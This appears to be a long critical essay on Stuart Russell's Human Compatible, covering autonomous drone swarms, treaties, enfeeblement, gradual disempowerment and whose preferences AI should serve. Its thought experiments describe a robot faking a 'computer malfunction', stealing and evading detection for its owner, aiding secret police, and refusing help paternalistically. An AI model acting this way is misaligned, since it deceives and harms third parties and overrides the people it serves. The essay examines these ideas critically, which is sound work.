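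Russell and his co-authors replied by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Few countries have had a better reason to develop countermeasures quickly, yet after nine months and 40,000 bomber sorties British defences were at most 1.5% effective, worse than at the start. Russell conceded to Crowder that the boast about unstoppable drones comes from a fictional salesman, who "would say that". But he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. He said that the Defense Department had been looking for one for more than a decade, though he couldn't be sure it had failed because some of its work was secret.

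Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. If each drone that gets through kills one person, then:

deaths = drones launched × share that get through

A group with 100 pilots can launch 100 piloted drones at a time. Suppose another group has no pilots but owns 50,000 autonomous drones.

| Share that get through | Deaths from 100 piloted drones | Deaths from 50,000 autonomous drones | Autonomous drones needed to kill 25,000 |
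|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 25% | 25 | 12,500 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 500 | 2,500,000 |

Even against the best defence in the table, the autonomous attack kills five times as many people as the piloted one could if every drone hit. This part of Russell's argument is simple arithmetic, since autonomy removes the limit that the number of operators used to set. But the quality of the defence alone determines whether the autonomous attack kills 500 people, which would be a very large terrorist attack, or 25,000, which would be mass destruction. Neither case involves any operators.

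The Modern War Institute's article argues that armed autonomous swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. In the formula, this holds as long as the share of drones that get through stays above zero, because the attacker can always add more. At an invented price of $500 per drone, killing 25,000 people would cost $25 million against the weakest defence in the table and $1.25 billion against the strongest. Russell and his co-authors cite an estimate that the Islamic State group, ISIS, had a budget of $2 billion in 2015, so it might have been able to afford even the larger sum. But that would have taken most of a year's income, and the group would also have needed to find someone willing to sell it 2.5 million weapons.

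The share of drones that a defence stops can also fall as the swarm grows. If a gun can shoot down ten drones a minute and an attack lasts five minutes, the gun stops 50 drones, which is half of a swarm of 100 but a thousandth of a swarm of 50,000. Russell had this weakness in mind when he told Crowder about a US Navy laser that could deal with only one drone at a time. Netting over a window has no such limit and may stop the thousandth drone as well as the first, so Scharre's chicken wire is a better reply than it sounds. But it protects only people who are indoors and have had time to prepare. Someone would also have to put it up everywhere an attack might come, and Russell makes the same objection to using friendly swarms as a defence.

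Defences have done much better in recent fighting than they did in the Blitz. Choussat (2026) writes that 75% of some types of drones now in production never reach their targets, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. But many of those losses come from jamming the radio link or the satellite navigation, and an autonomous drone has no radio link to jam. Autonomy can therefore raise the share of drones that get through as well as the number launched, and for this reason Choussat expects today's defences to become much less effective. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The cat and mouse game of preventing drone nightmares* expects neither side to gain a lasting advantage. That is only moderately reassuring, because an attacker can choose a time when the defence is behind, or a city that has no defences.

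### Terrorists and treaties

Scharre's remaining two assumptions concern terrorists. Russell and his co-authors argue that mass-produced drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and much less to use, because they don't require training, housing and transporting fighters. States can already attack with thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but terrorist groups can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons. An arms race would therefore shift power from states, which treaties and trade partly restrain, to groups with no such ties. But they say that ISIS could have bought millions of drones "if they were available on the black market", and Scharre mainly disputes whether they would be available.

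Scharre replied in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He observed that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about how it will turn out, because much depends on politics and institutions. In the preceding weeks, one armed group had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and another had used three remote-controlled boats to attack a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre conceded that he expected more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate. But he still thought it unlikely that such groups would ever carry out attacks large enough to count as mass destruction.

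War on the Rocks describes a more pessimistic report from the same month, which predicted that terrorists would use swarms for rapid, coordinated attacks. Both predictions are weak evidence, but the two examples are informative. Thirteen drones is far fewer than 50,000, and a group that builds its own in a workshop can't reach the larger number by buying more parts, because it soon runs short of people to assemble them. It needs either a factory or somebody else's stockpile to get that many.

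Scharre and Russell partly agree about what a ban could achieve. Scharre wrote that it would not stop terrorists from making crude robotic weapons, since hobby drones and the necessary software are already everywhere. Russell agrees that they will be able to make small numbers. He told Crowder that anyone with a few dozen drones may as well pilot them by hand, since human pilots were still more effective, and that autonomy is necessary only for tens of thousands. A treaty is meant to keep large quantities off the market.

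Russell's model for controlling autonomous weapons is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find and follow, yet nobody mass-produces them. Russell gives much of the credit to the chemical industry, which must check its customers' identities and report large orders. The treaty on biological weapons has no such arrangements and no verification system, which he considers a serious weakness. Drone makers could check customers and report orders in the same way. They could also limit where a drone will fly or build in a way to disable it remotely. He admits that people can defeat every computer security measure, but thinks these precautions are still worth having.

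Both sides of the argument cite Syria's use of chemical weapons. Russell uses it to show that a state which breaks the rules, even with small amounts, faces a very harsh response. Robert Marks, the engineer who quotes Scharre in Mind Matters, uses it to show that treaties are only of use "among the honorable". Both are partly right, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not save the people whom the Syrian government gassed, but it may well have kept the weapons rare. A treaty on autonomous weapons with the same record would do very little to prevent a single assassination by drone, but a great deal to prevent an attack by 50,000 drones at once.

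The comparison with chemicals has a weak point that Russell doesn't discuss. A large order for an ingredient of nerve gas is suspicious in itself, but a large order for drones may come from a delivery or light-show company. The software that would turn the drones into weapons costs nothing to copy and doesn't have to come from a supplier. Inspectors would probably have to watch for explosives and for weapons that armies buy in bulk. It is also harder to tell whether a weapon is autonomous than whether a drum contains nerve gas.

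Scharre also argued that a ban might not cover the weapons in the film, because they are "actually fairly discriminate". The laws of war forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a drone that kills only one chosen person distinguishes very well. A treaty based on Russell's argument would therefore have to ban weapons for how many people they could kill, however accurately they killed each one. That might also provide the threshold he finds missing, since the first use of a banned weapon would be a violation even if it killed only one person.

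In 2017, Russell put the chance of a ban on autonomous weapons within ten years at less than 50%. He thought an informal moratorium or a partial ban might come first.

The partial ban he had in mind would cover weapons aimed at people and might still allow autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat, where mass killing is less of a danger.

### What the Swiss tested

Russell writes on page 111 that he has been told the Swiss Defense Department had already "built and tested a real Slaughterbot" and found it feasible and lethal. He does not name his source, and the book has no note for the claim.

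The test the Swiss made public was much narrower. In April 2018 the defence department's drone and robotics centre, referring to the film, tried a three-gram explosive charge on a model of a human head. It concluded that the injuries would leave very little chance of survival. This answered the fair question of whether so small a charge could kill, but the test apparently involved no drone that could find or recognise anybody.

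Höpflinger, the head of the centre, later contradicted the larger claim. In *Stand und Entwicklung militärischer Roboter* (2022), he confirms that three grams can be lethal and says that most of the individual technologies exist. But he calls their combination into something like a slaughterbot "reine Fiktion" (pure fiction), though also a possible future threat. If his own department had built a working slaughterbot before Russell's book went to press, he either didn't know or was hiding it. It seems much more likely that the story of the model head became exaggerated as people retold it.

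Höpflinger also reports that in 2022 robots still had considerably more difficulty operating in cities and inside buildings than on open ground, and that nobody had coordinated a swarm of military drones outside laboratory conditions. The film's attackers need to be able to operate in these places and coordinate a swarm. On defence he is closer to Russell, reporting that even single small drones were already causing armed forces trouble.

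### The Reith Lecture and other dangers

In December 2021, around the time of the sequel, the BBC broadcast Russell's Reith Lecture on AI in warfare. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist who had written a book on the ethics of autonomous weapons, responded the same day. His university published his comments as *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*. He warned that AI could increase the militarisation of space and that robots could make it possible to fight over resources in places too hostile for soldiers, such as the poles and the deep oceans.

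Russell's argument about scale hardly applies to weapons on the sea floor, where there are no crowds to kill. The partial ban he described to Crowder might even permit autonomous weapons under water. Russell could still be right about cities, and "miss the point" seems too strong for a disagreement about which wars to worry about. But Leveringhaus is right that treating mass killing as the main objection gives governments no reason to refrain from using autonomous weapons where there are no civilians.

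Scharre's main worry is a "flash war", which escalates faster than people can control it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares future combat to stock markets, where programs trade within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes before anyone could step in. Armies that hand decisions to machines to keep up with each other could end up in such a war even if neither side had a large swarm or wanted to kill civilians. Defenses such as chicken wire would not prevent it.

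## The argument about dependence and enfeeblement

The armies Scharre describes hand decisions to machines because they fear falling behind an enemy. In the last pages of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes people who do so to save effort. He fears that they will become "enfeebled" over the generations, and later writers on AI risk named this danger "enfeeblement".

Russell introduces the argument through E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which an intelligent infrastructure called the Machine meets every human need. People avoid meeting face to face, many are obese, and they have something like video calls and online lectures. They depend on the Machine more and more while understanding it less and less. Ritual incantations replace engineering knowledge and can't stop the Machine from slowly deteriorating. Kuno, the main character, sees what is happening but can't prevent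 it. He complains that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so, and that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

On page 255 Russell puts a number on what people could lose. More than 100 billion people have lived on Earth, and he estimates that they spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching so that civilisation could continue:

100 billion people × about 10 years each = 1 trillion person-years

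The ten years follow from his other two figures. Until now nobody could avoid this effort, because knowledge in a book is of no use until someone reads and understands it, so each generation had to relearn what its civilisation knew. Now people can put their knowledge into machines that can use it unaided. Once the practical reason for passing it on disappears, Russell thinks the process will be very hard to reverse, and the trillion years of learning would "in a real sense, be lost". People would become passengers on an endless cruise run by machines, as in *WALL-E*, the 2008 animated film in which robots look after the humans aboard a spaceship.

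The figure of a trillion person-years overstates the loss. Most of those years went into relearning what the previous generation already knew, so the figure is closer to a measure of the effort spent maintaining knowledge than of the amount accumulated. About eight billion people are alive today, and if each spent ten years learning, they could relearn everything in 80 billion person-years. The machines would still hold the knowledge and could presumably teach it, but giving people a reason to learn it would be much harder.

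Forster's story and *WALL-E* also illustrate different disasters. Forster's Machine breaks down and nobody can repair it, which better maintenance might prevent. Russell's cruise goes on forever, so more reliable machines would not solve the problem. He objects to both outcomes, but in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he put more weight on the loss of purpose. He said that a future in which most people live with very little autonomy, knowledge or learning would be a disaster, as would nuclear war and climate change. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a comfortable, aimless life would need to worry only about the machines breaking down.

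### Striving, authority and the pyramid

Russell prepares this argument in Chapter 4, where he discusses work. He thinks that machines may do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people within a few decades. The economist John Maynard Keynes foresaw something similar in 1930, and wrote that humanity's permanent problem would then be how to use its freedom. A universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, could cover people's living costs, but whether they would be content depends on their psychology. Keynes distinguished "purposive" people, who are always working for some later reward, from "delightful" ones, who can enjoy things directly, and he expected the instinct to strive to fade. Russell observes that proposals for a basic income rest on the assumption that most people are the delightful sort. He suspects instead that lasting fulfilment comes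 from achieving something difficult, or at least trying to, such as climbing Everest rather than being dropped on the summit by helicopter.

He would therefore like people to make a living by helping each other, as tutors, therapists, companions and teachers of what Keynes called the art of life. Such work often pays badly now. Russell compares childcare with orthopaedic surgery, which pays well partly because it draws on centuries of research into how to mend bones. The science of happiness and fulfilment is still very weak. He wants universities to build that science and train people in it, which he expects to take decades. If this worked, people would have a practical reason to go on learning, which would answer part of the problem he raises in chapter 10. But the plan covers only skills that people use to help each other, so a country could still end up with nobody who understands its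 power grid.

Russell then discusses machines that take over authority. He objects to lifelike robots because they appeal directly to people's emotions and might therefore be harder to switch off than a squat grey box. He objects more strongly to machines that decide what happens to particular people, such as whether a prisoner gets parole, because those people lose the right to take part in decisions that affect them. Even if the real decision-makers are the humans who commissioned the machine, they evidently didn't think individual circumstances were worth their time. He sees this as a possible symptom of a coming split between an elite served by humans and an underclass "served, and controlled, by machines". European data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects on them. In 2019 Russell was unsure how much difference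 this would make, since leaving the decision to the machine is so often easier, faster and cheaper.

Authority can also pass to machines gradually. Airlines first used computers to help construct flight schedules, then let them allocate crews, book seats and manage routine maintenance, and later had them reroute planes when something went wrong. Each step was good for the airline and its passengers. But the staff may end up supplying information to the system and fixing its bugs without understanding how it works as a whole. Russell thinks it becomes clear who is in charge when such a system fails, as on 3 April 2018, when a computer glitch delayed or cancelled 15,000 flights in Europe.

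Russell ends chapter 4 by comparing technology to a pyramid of machinery that has gradually raised people off the ground. Someone who keeps enough understanding, authority and autonomy can stand on top of it like a demigod. A warehouse worker for an online retailer is more productive than her predecessors because robots bring her the storage bins, but algorithms decide where she stands and which items she picks. Russell describes her as "already partly buried in the pyramid" and expects machines to take over the rest of her job before long.

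The warehouse worker does not fit well with the argument of chapter 10 because, like Russell's housepainters, she never chose the handover. On page 255 Russell blames individuals who would rather not make the effort, but his best examples in chapter 4 are of organisations that find it cheaper to do without people's understanding.

### A tragedy of the commons

Russell expects well-designed machines to object to this dependence. They may understand that people value autonomy and competence, and insist that people stay responsible for their own well-being. But "myopic, lazy humans" may overrule them. He calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each person acts in their own interest and everyone ends up worse off. It may seem pointless for any one person to spend years acquiring skills that machines already have, but if everyone thinks that way, humanity loses its autonomy.

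Russell makes this argument without numbers, but an invented example shows how it works. In a group of 1,000 people, someone who learns a skill loses 10 in effort and gains 4 in pay or satisfaction. Everyone in the group, including the learner, also gains 0.02.

| Other people who learn | Result for a person who learns | Result for a person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.98 | 0 |
| 500 | 4.02 | 10 |
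| 999 | 14 | 19.98 |

Whatever the others do, a person who learns ends up 5.98 worse off than one who doesn't, so nobody learns and everyone gets 0. If all 1,000 had learned, each would have gained 4 + 20 − 10 = 14. The machines cause this by lowering the learner's own return to 4. Suppose employers used to pay enough for the skill to make that return 15. Everyone would then have learned it for selfish reasons, and others would have benefited as a side effect.

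The model's most important assumption is that one person's skill benefits other people. Everyone learning is better than nobody learning only if 4 plus 1,000 times that benefit exceeds 10, so the benefit to each person must be more than 0.006. Below that, people lose nothing by giving the skill up together, just as most households lost nothing when they stopped making their own candles. And if machines do everything better, it isn't obvious how anyone benefits from a neighbour's skill.

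*Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic analysis of reliance on AI, suggests that people practise their skills too little because they consider what their abilities will be worth to themselves later, but not the wider benefit to others. Everyone benefits from living among people who can check what AI produces, correct errors in shared knowledge and train the next generation. This is a good reason to keep up skills in engineering, medicine and law, but much less of a reason to worry about handwriting.

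*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses a formal model that has a similar structure and adds a feedback loop. When people work something out for themselves, they also add to what the community knows, whereas AI supplies the answer without adding to that shared knowledge. As the shared knowledge deteriorates, the AI becomes less reliable too, because it draws on the same knowledge. Shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs, and professional norms, curiosity or institutional obligations may stop them from doing so.

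The table leaves out this possibility because it gives everyone the same payoffs. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 people enjoy learning so much that it returns 12 to them. They will learn regardless of what the others do, and everyone else will get 6 from their efforts instead of nothing. People still study chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades, and Russell's remarks about Everest imply that many people would go on striving without any practical need. But they may choose skills like mountaineering rather than ones that others depend on, like sewage treatment.

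Russell also runs together two explanations, myopia and a commons problem, that call for different remedies. Each person in the table calculates correctly and the bad result follows anyway, so nobody there is myopic or lazy. A myopic person gives up something that would have been worth the effort even for that person alone. Myopia might call for better habits or advice, but governments have ordinary ways of dealing with a commons. If the government pays each learner 6 and taxes everyone 6 to fund it, learning becomes slightly better than not learning, and everyone still ends up with 14. Compulsory schooling works in much the same way. Russell doesn't discuss either remedy and goes straight to culture.

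### The cultural remedy

Russell writes that the solution "seems to be cultural, not technical". He wants a movement that turns people's ideals and preferences towards autonomy, agency and ability and away from self-indulgence and dependency, and he compares it to a modern, cultural version of ancient Sparta's military ethos. In the model, this would work if the admiration of others were worth at least 6 to anyone who learned. He admits that it would mean "human preference engineering on a global scale" and radical changes in how society works, and he adds that people might need superintelligent machines to help them design and carry out the solution.

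This is the kind of deliberate engineering that Russell urges extreme caution about on page 245. His example is social and educational reform, again perhaps with the help of machines, to make people more altruistic and less sadistic, proud or envious. He never explains why engineering a love of autonomy should be safer than engineering altruism. Engineering a love of autonomy may be harder to do honestly, because a campaign that made people want independence would also show how easily someone else can shape what they want.

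The open-ended experiences he finds more acceptable, such as travel and debate, would avoid some of this. For example, every high-school student could spend a few months living in at least two other cultures. But such experiences seem weak substitutes for the need to earn a living, and they are much milder than Sparta's methods.

Russell's explanation in the 80,000 Hours interview makes the remedy look even harder. He argues that scientific curiosity isn't natural, since a child raised by wolves would not take up physics, and that it emerged over thousands of years of culture. On his account, societies reward learning with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because they have needed competent people. Once that need disappears, he thinks the culture of learning might "decay very rapidly" unless people take steps to prevent it. But if need created the culture, a movement to preserve learning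 would have to succeed without the need that sustained it. Sparta's ethos was useful because Sparta had wars to fight. Prizes for skills that nobody uses might mainly teach people to collect prizes, as with the points for visiting the sick in his example.

The book closes by comparing machines to parents. A parent can tie a child's shoelaces but eventually chooses not to, and the child comes to understand this. Russell asks whether far superior machines will always treat humanity this way, and answers "I suspect not", because children can't switch their parents off. He doesn't expect people to become pets or zoo animals either, and says that nothing in the present world resembles the relationship people will have with beneficial machines.

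Yet in the interview he uses the shoelaces to explain how a well-designed machine should behave. People don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a machine that serves their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, "just as parents do". This is hard to reconcile with the reason he gives in the book for rejecting the comparison. A parent's refusal works because the child can't overrule it, but Russell insists that people must be able to overrule machines. Children also grow up, and after a few months of practice they tie their laces as well as their parents do. An adult who learns to do what a machine does better will never catch up, and will always be tempted to let the machine do it.

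### From lazy people to competing firms

Other researchers soon included enfeeblement in their lists of AI risks. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of assistance or interference from AI. They add that people and institutions with poorer judgement might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, so enfeeblement could increase other risks, including some unrelated to AI. They also want societies to agree on measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, so that people would notice a widespread decline. Russell proposes no such measures, though researchers have since begun to measure the loss of particular skills.

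Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list enfeeblement second among the eight speculative hazards in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They too mention *WALL-E* and fear that humanity could lose the ability to govern itself, but they give a different reason for the handover. As the world speeds up, organisations may voluntarily cede control to AI to keep up, and people who lose their place in an industry may find it hard to return. People then have few incentives to gain knowledge or skills.

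*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), on which Hendrycks also worked, develops this further by treating enfeeblement as a result of competition between companies. A firm that refuses to replace its staff with AI loses to firms that replace theirs, just as a clothing company with hand looms couldn't compete with one that had industrial looms. As the economy becomes faster and more complicated, its problems seem to require still more AI. In the paper's example, people begin by letting AI draft their emails and end up unable to look after themselves. By then they also can't switch off the systems they depend on, even if those systems start to do harm, so enfeeblement would make the control problem worse.

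Competition explains the warehouse worker's case much better than laziness does. Individuals face it too. *Cognitive Debt* describes an arms race in which everyone would prefer to use AI less but keeps using it to avoid falling behind. Russell's cultural movement could make these people unhappy about their choices without changing what they choose. A firm that insisted on human understanding at every step would be admirable but might soon go bankrupt. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore recommends regulation, human oversight of important decisions and international coordination, so that careful firms and countries don't lose to careless ones.

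By 2024 the idea had become a standard entry in lists of AI risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines earlier lists, includes becoming "cognitively enfeebled" in its category for the loss of human agency and autonomy.

### Losing influence without losing skill

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power. Unlike Russell, who worries that people will lose their abilities, they worry that people may no longer be needed.

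Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting or boycotting a company. But the systems also depend on human labour and thought, and they consider this dependence more important and easier to overlook. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore have to produce what people want. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them. If AI can replace people in all these roles, the pressure to serve them weakens.

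Kulveit and colleagues support the argument about states with the example of countries that rely on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, so they have less need to listen to them. The example is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades.

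If the argument is right, Russell's cultural remedy might not protect people even if it succeeded completely. Suppose all 1,000 people in the earlier model learn the skill. They are competent, curious and self-reliant, but machines do the same work for less, so no employer or government needs them. The subsidy for learning is also in doubt, because states paid for public education partly to get an educated workforce, and a state that no longer needs one has less reason to pay.

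A universal basic income looks riskier for the same reason. Russell sees its main weakness as the possibility that people need to strive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on payments from the state no longer support it with their taxes, which shifts power from them to the state. They call this "shifting the burden" because an economic remedy makes people more dependent on the government behaving well.

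They also describe how the loss of skill can begin before the machines are in use. When people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to train them, which makes automation more necessary. Russell had already noticed an example on page 119, where he writes that few young Americans wanted to become truck drivers because they expected self-driving trucks, and that the resulting shortage of drivers was hastening automation.

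In the milder outcome, people would stay rich through investments or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst outcome, they could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems would put these to more profitable use, and humanity may die out. The paper's argument for the milder outcome is much stronger, because extinction would also require governments to let people starve amid enormous wealth or to lose the power to prevent it.

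Russell himself had moved towards this explanation by then. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper he wrote with Andrew Critch, in which companies hand control to AI so they can act faster and trade with other automated companies. The companies eventually form a closed "production web" with no economic reason to protect human well-being. Critch and Russell conclude that preventing this requires regulatory foresight and coordination, a more political answer than the one in *Human Compatible*.

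Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, taxing its profits, requiring human oversight and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They also want cultural norms that support human agency, a proposal close to Russell's. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since every limit costs money and whoever evades it benefits. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

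*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the paper together with a related scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes a collapse. It says such accounts assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages first rise and then collapse before machines can do every task. For a time, people would therefore have a strong reason to resist while the economy still needed some of them, and strikes, elections or bans could slow AI down.

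Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country that holds back may fall behind those that don't. This is a serious obstacle for a country acting alone, but much less of one if the leading countries slow down together.

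## Whether the book's own remedy covers these risks

Machines built on Russell's three principles can't protect anyone from people who refuse to follow those principles. Russell discusses this on page 253, in a section of about a page headed "Misuse". He expects regulation to be painful for the software industry but "intolerable for Dr. Evil", his example of someone plotting world domination in an underground bunker. Criminals, terrorists and rogue states would have a reason to get round design limits, because they want machines that will control weapons or commit crimes for them.

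Russell mainly expects villains like Dr. Evil to lose control of what they build, which makes their misuse a control problem too. Dr. Evil would then face the same problem as the person who asked for less acidic oceans, though what he asked for was worse.

The argument depends on Dr. Evil doing without the safe design, and it isn't clear that he would. On page 179 Russell is optimistic partly because there are strong economic incentives to build machines that defer to people. Dr. Evil also wants a machine that defers to him. He objects only to one that takes his victims into account, and a machine could defer to him without doing that. The off-switch argument involves a machine that is uncertain what one person wants and treats that person's behaviour as evidence, and that person could be Dr. Evil.

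If Russell's research succeeds, villains who copy this half of it will be less likely to lose control of their machines and more likely to get what they want. That may still be better than a runaway superintelligence, since humanity might outlive the villains. But Russell doesn't discuss this danger on page 253.

### Misuse that works as intended

Most of the misuses in chapter 4, such as surveillance and targeted killing, cause harm when the machine does what its user wants. Loss of control could make some of them worse. For example, blackmail software that maximises payments might start targeting its owner's relatives. Russell's design could prevent that, but the owner could still use the software to blackmail the intended victims.

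The owners also have little practical reason to give up the standard model, because they can easily reset such limited machines. If a face-recognition system flags the wrong people, the secret police can switch it off, correct it and start again.

Russell separates the two problems in a later essay, "If We Succeed", which Wladawsky-Berger quotes in a blog post. Russell lists cybercrime, surveillance, disinformation and autonomous weapons among the concerns AI already raises. He then writes that his concern "is with the potential consequences of success" in creating general-purpose AI, and presents his design as the answer to that concern.

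### Whose preferences count

The three principles refer to "human preferences" without specifying whose. Chapter 9 considers two answers, using a robot called Robbie and its owner, Harriet.

Robbie the robot could be loyal to Harriet alone. In Russell's example, she has arranged to meet a secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, so Robbie delays the secretary-general's plane with a "computer malfunction". Robbie would know that Harriet didn't want this if she cared about other people. If she didn't, Robbie might also steal from bank accounts for her. Making Harriet legally liable for whatever Robbie does would not help, because Robbie would avoid detection. Even without committing crimes, Robbie would jump queues and walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. And if Harriet enjoyed other people's suffering, Robbie would look for ways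 to cause it.

The same problem affects content-selection algorithms, because platforms own them. An algorithm designed to satisfy a company that wants clicks would keep changing users' tastes if that produced more clicks. Russell expects that rules will eventually prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences or cause addiction, though he thinks the industry will resist.

Alternatively, Robbie could give everyone's preferences equal weight. When Harriet comes home hungry, Robbie then tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on how much she paid, and that society might compensate her when Robbie helps other people.

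Equal weight has another difficulty, which is that some people want others to suffer. Russell represents a person's overall utility as their own well-being plus a "caring factor" multiplied by someone else's well-being. If Alice's caring factor towards Bob is C, and Robbie maximises the sum of their utilities, then:

weight that Robbie gives to Bob's well-being = 1 + C

If Alice dislikes Bob and her factor C towards him is −0.5, Bob's well-being counts half as much. Russell works with two people, but in a larger population the factors add up. Suppose a million people each have a factor of −0.00001 towards a member of a despised minority. The total is −10, so that person's weight is 1 − 10 = −9, and Robbie increases the sum by making the person miserable.

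Russell's solution comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person creates no duty to help that person hurt another. Machines should therefore give no weight to malice. Russell is less sure about envy and pride, which have the same mathematical effect but are very common and may be essential to people's self-esteem. The example of the minority suggests that he can't be very lenient, since even slight resentment becomes dangerous when enough people share it.

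### A secret policeman and a soldier

Suppose a Stasi officer owns the robot Robbie, which is loyal to him. Robbie learns that the officer wants the names of dissidents and supplies them. Because it is uncertain about his preferences, it checks with him before reporting a doubtful case. Robbie follows all three principles with respect to the officer, even though its reports send the dissidents to prison.

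An impartial Robbie would give the dissidents' wish to be left alone as much weight as the officer's wish to catch them. Russell describes a similar case on page 179, where an official demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university education. A machine that observed him would learn that he wants his children to do well, rather than learning to take bribes itself, and would look for ways to help that didn't harm anyone else. Likewise, the officer may only want a promotion, and Robbie could help him get one without informing on anybody.

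But impartiality doesn't guarantee that Robbie will refuse. Suppose surveillance makes ten million people feel safer, by 0.01 each, and costs a thousand dissidents 50 each:

- total gain: 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000
- total loss: 1,000 × 50 = 50,000

Robbie would then support the surveillance. Harsanyi's rule makes no difference because nobody in this example is malicious. Russell's best reply is on page 219, where he discusses removing one person's organs to save five others. He says a utilitarian would reject this because everyone would live in fear of being next. The same fear could lead Robbie to oppose the surveillance, but only if enough people expected the police to come for them too.

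The secret police would not buy a robot that might side with dissidents. Russell's answer to the Somalia problem, which lets owners buy some loyalty from their robots, increases the risk because a state can pay far more for loyalty than Harriet can. If an arrest benefits the police by 5 units and harms the dissident by 100, Robbie will help once the police's preferences count for more than twenty times the dissident's. Society would have to limit how much loyalty anyone could buy, and a police state would be unlikely to impose that limit on itself.

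A loyal weapon would ask for confirmation when it was unsure of a target and would let its commander call it off, so it should kill fewer people by mistake. But it would also carry out a massacre if the commander clearly wanted one.

An impartial weapon would treat an enemy soldier's raised hands as evidence of what that soldier wants, and would give the soldier's life the same weight as its owner's. It might still fire on an invader if it calculated that this would save lives, but it might also conclude that fewer people would die if its own side surrendered. Even a government that only wanted to defend itself would be reluctant to rely on such a weapon against an enemy whose weapons were loyal. Russell doesn't propose building such weapons.

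### A machine that says no

The three principles come closer to preventing enfeeblement, since "preferences" covers a person's whole future life. On page 218 Russell returns to the example of Everest, which Harriet now wants to climb. A well-designed machine would understand that she wants the challenge. It would check her training and equipment, stay available in case of accident and perhaps accept her right to risk her life.

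A robot's loyalty to its owner is again a problem in the earlier example of 1,000 people, where learning a skill is a burden to the learner but helps everyone else. A loyal Robbie would advise Harriet not to learn it. An impartial Robbie would encourage her to learn, but she could overrule it or buy a loyal one instead. This is why Russell relies on a cultural movement.

### Policing and open-weight models

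If villains won't use safe designs, somebody has to stop them, which Russell calls "a very serious policing problem." He notes that the world is already losing to ordinary cybercrime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others, has proposed using beneficial superintelligent machines to find and destroy malicious ones. Russell agrees that people should use the tools they have, while limiting personal freedom as little as possible. But he finds little comfort in the idea of people hiding in bunkers while superintelligent machines fight, even if some are on humanity's side. The proposal also raises the surveillance problem from chapter 4, because a machine would have to inspect many innocent people's computers to find every malicious program.

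Russell would rather stop malicious systems early. He first wants an international campaign against cybercrime and an expansion of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty whose members agree on what counts as computer crime and help each other investigate it. Later efforts to prevent uncontrolled AI programs could use the same organisation. He hopes the campaign would also teach people that creating such programs is suicidal, like creating organisms that cause pandemics. For ordinary software, he suggests requiring programs to follow approved safe designs before anyone can sell them or connect them to the internet.

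The convention is a reasonable model for catching people who break into computers across borders, but a poor one for surveillance, because it isn't meant to catch governments that spy on their own citizens under their own laws. Russia and China had not joined when Russell wrote. The comparison with pandemics applies only to people who might lose control of their software. A blackmailer whose software works as intended has no reason to think that using it is suicidal.

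Stopping dangerous systems early is easier when only a few companies have them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, make this much harder. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

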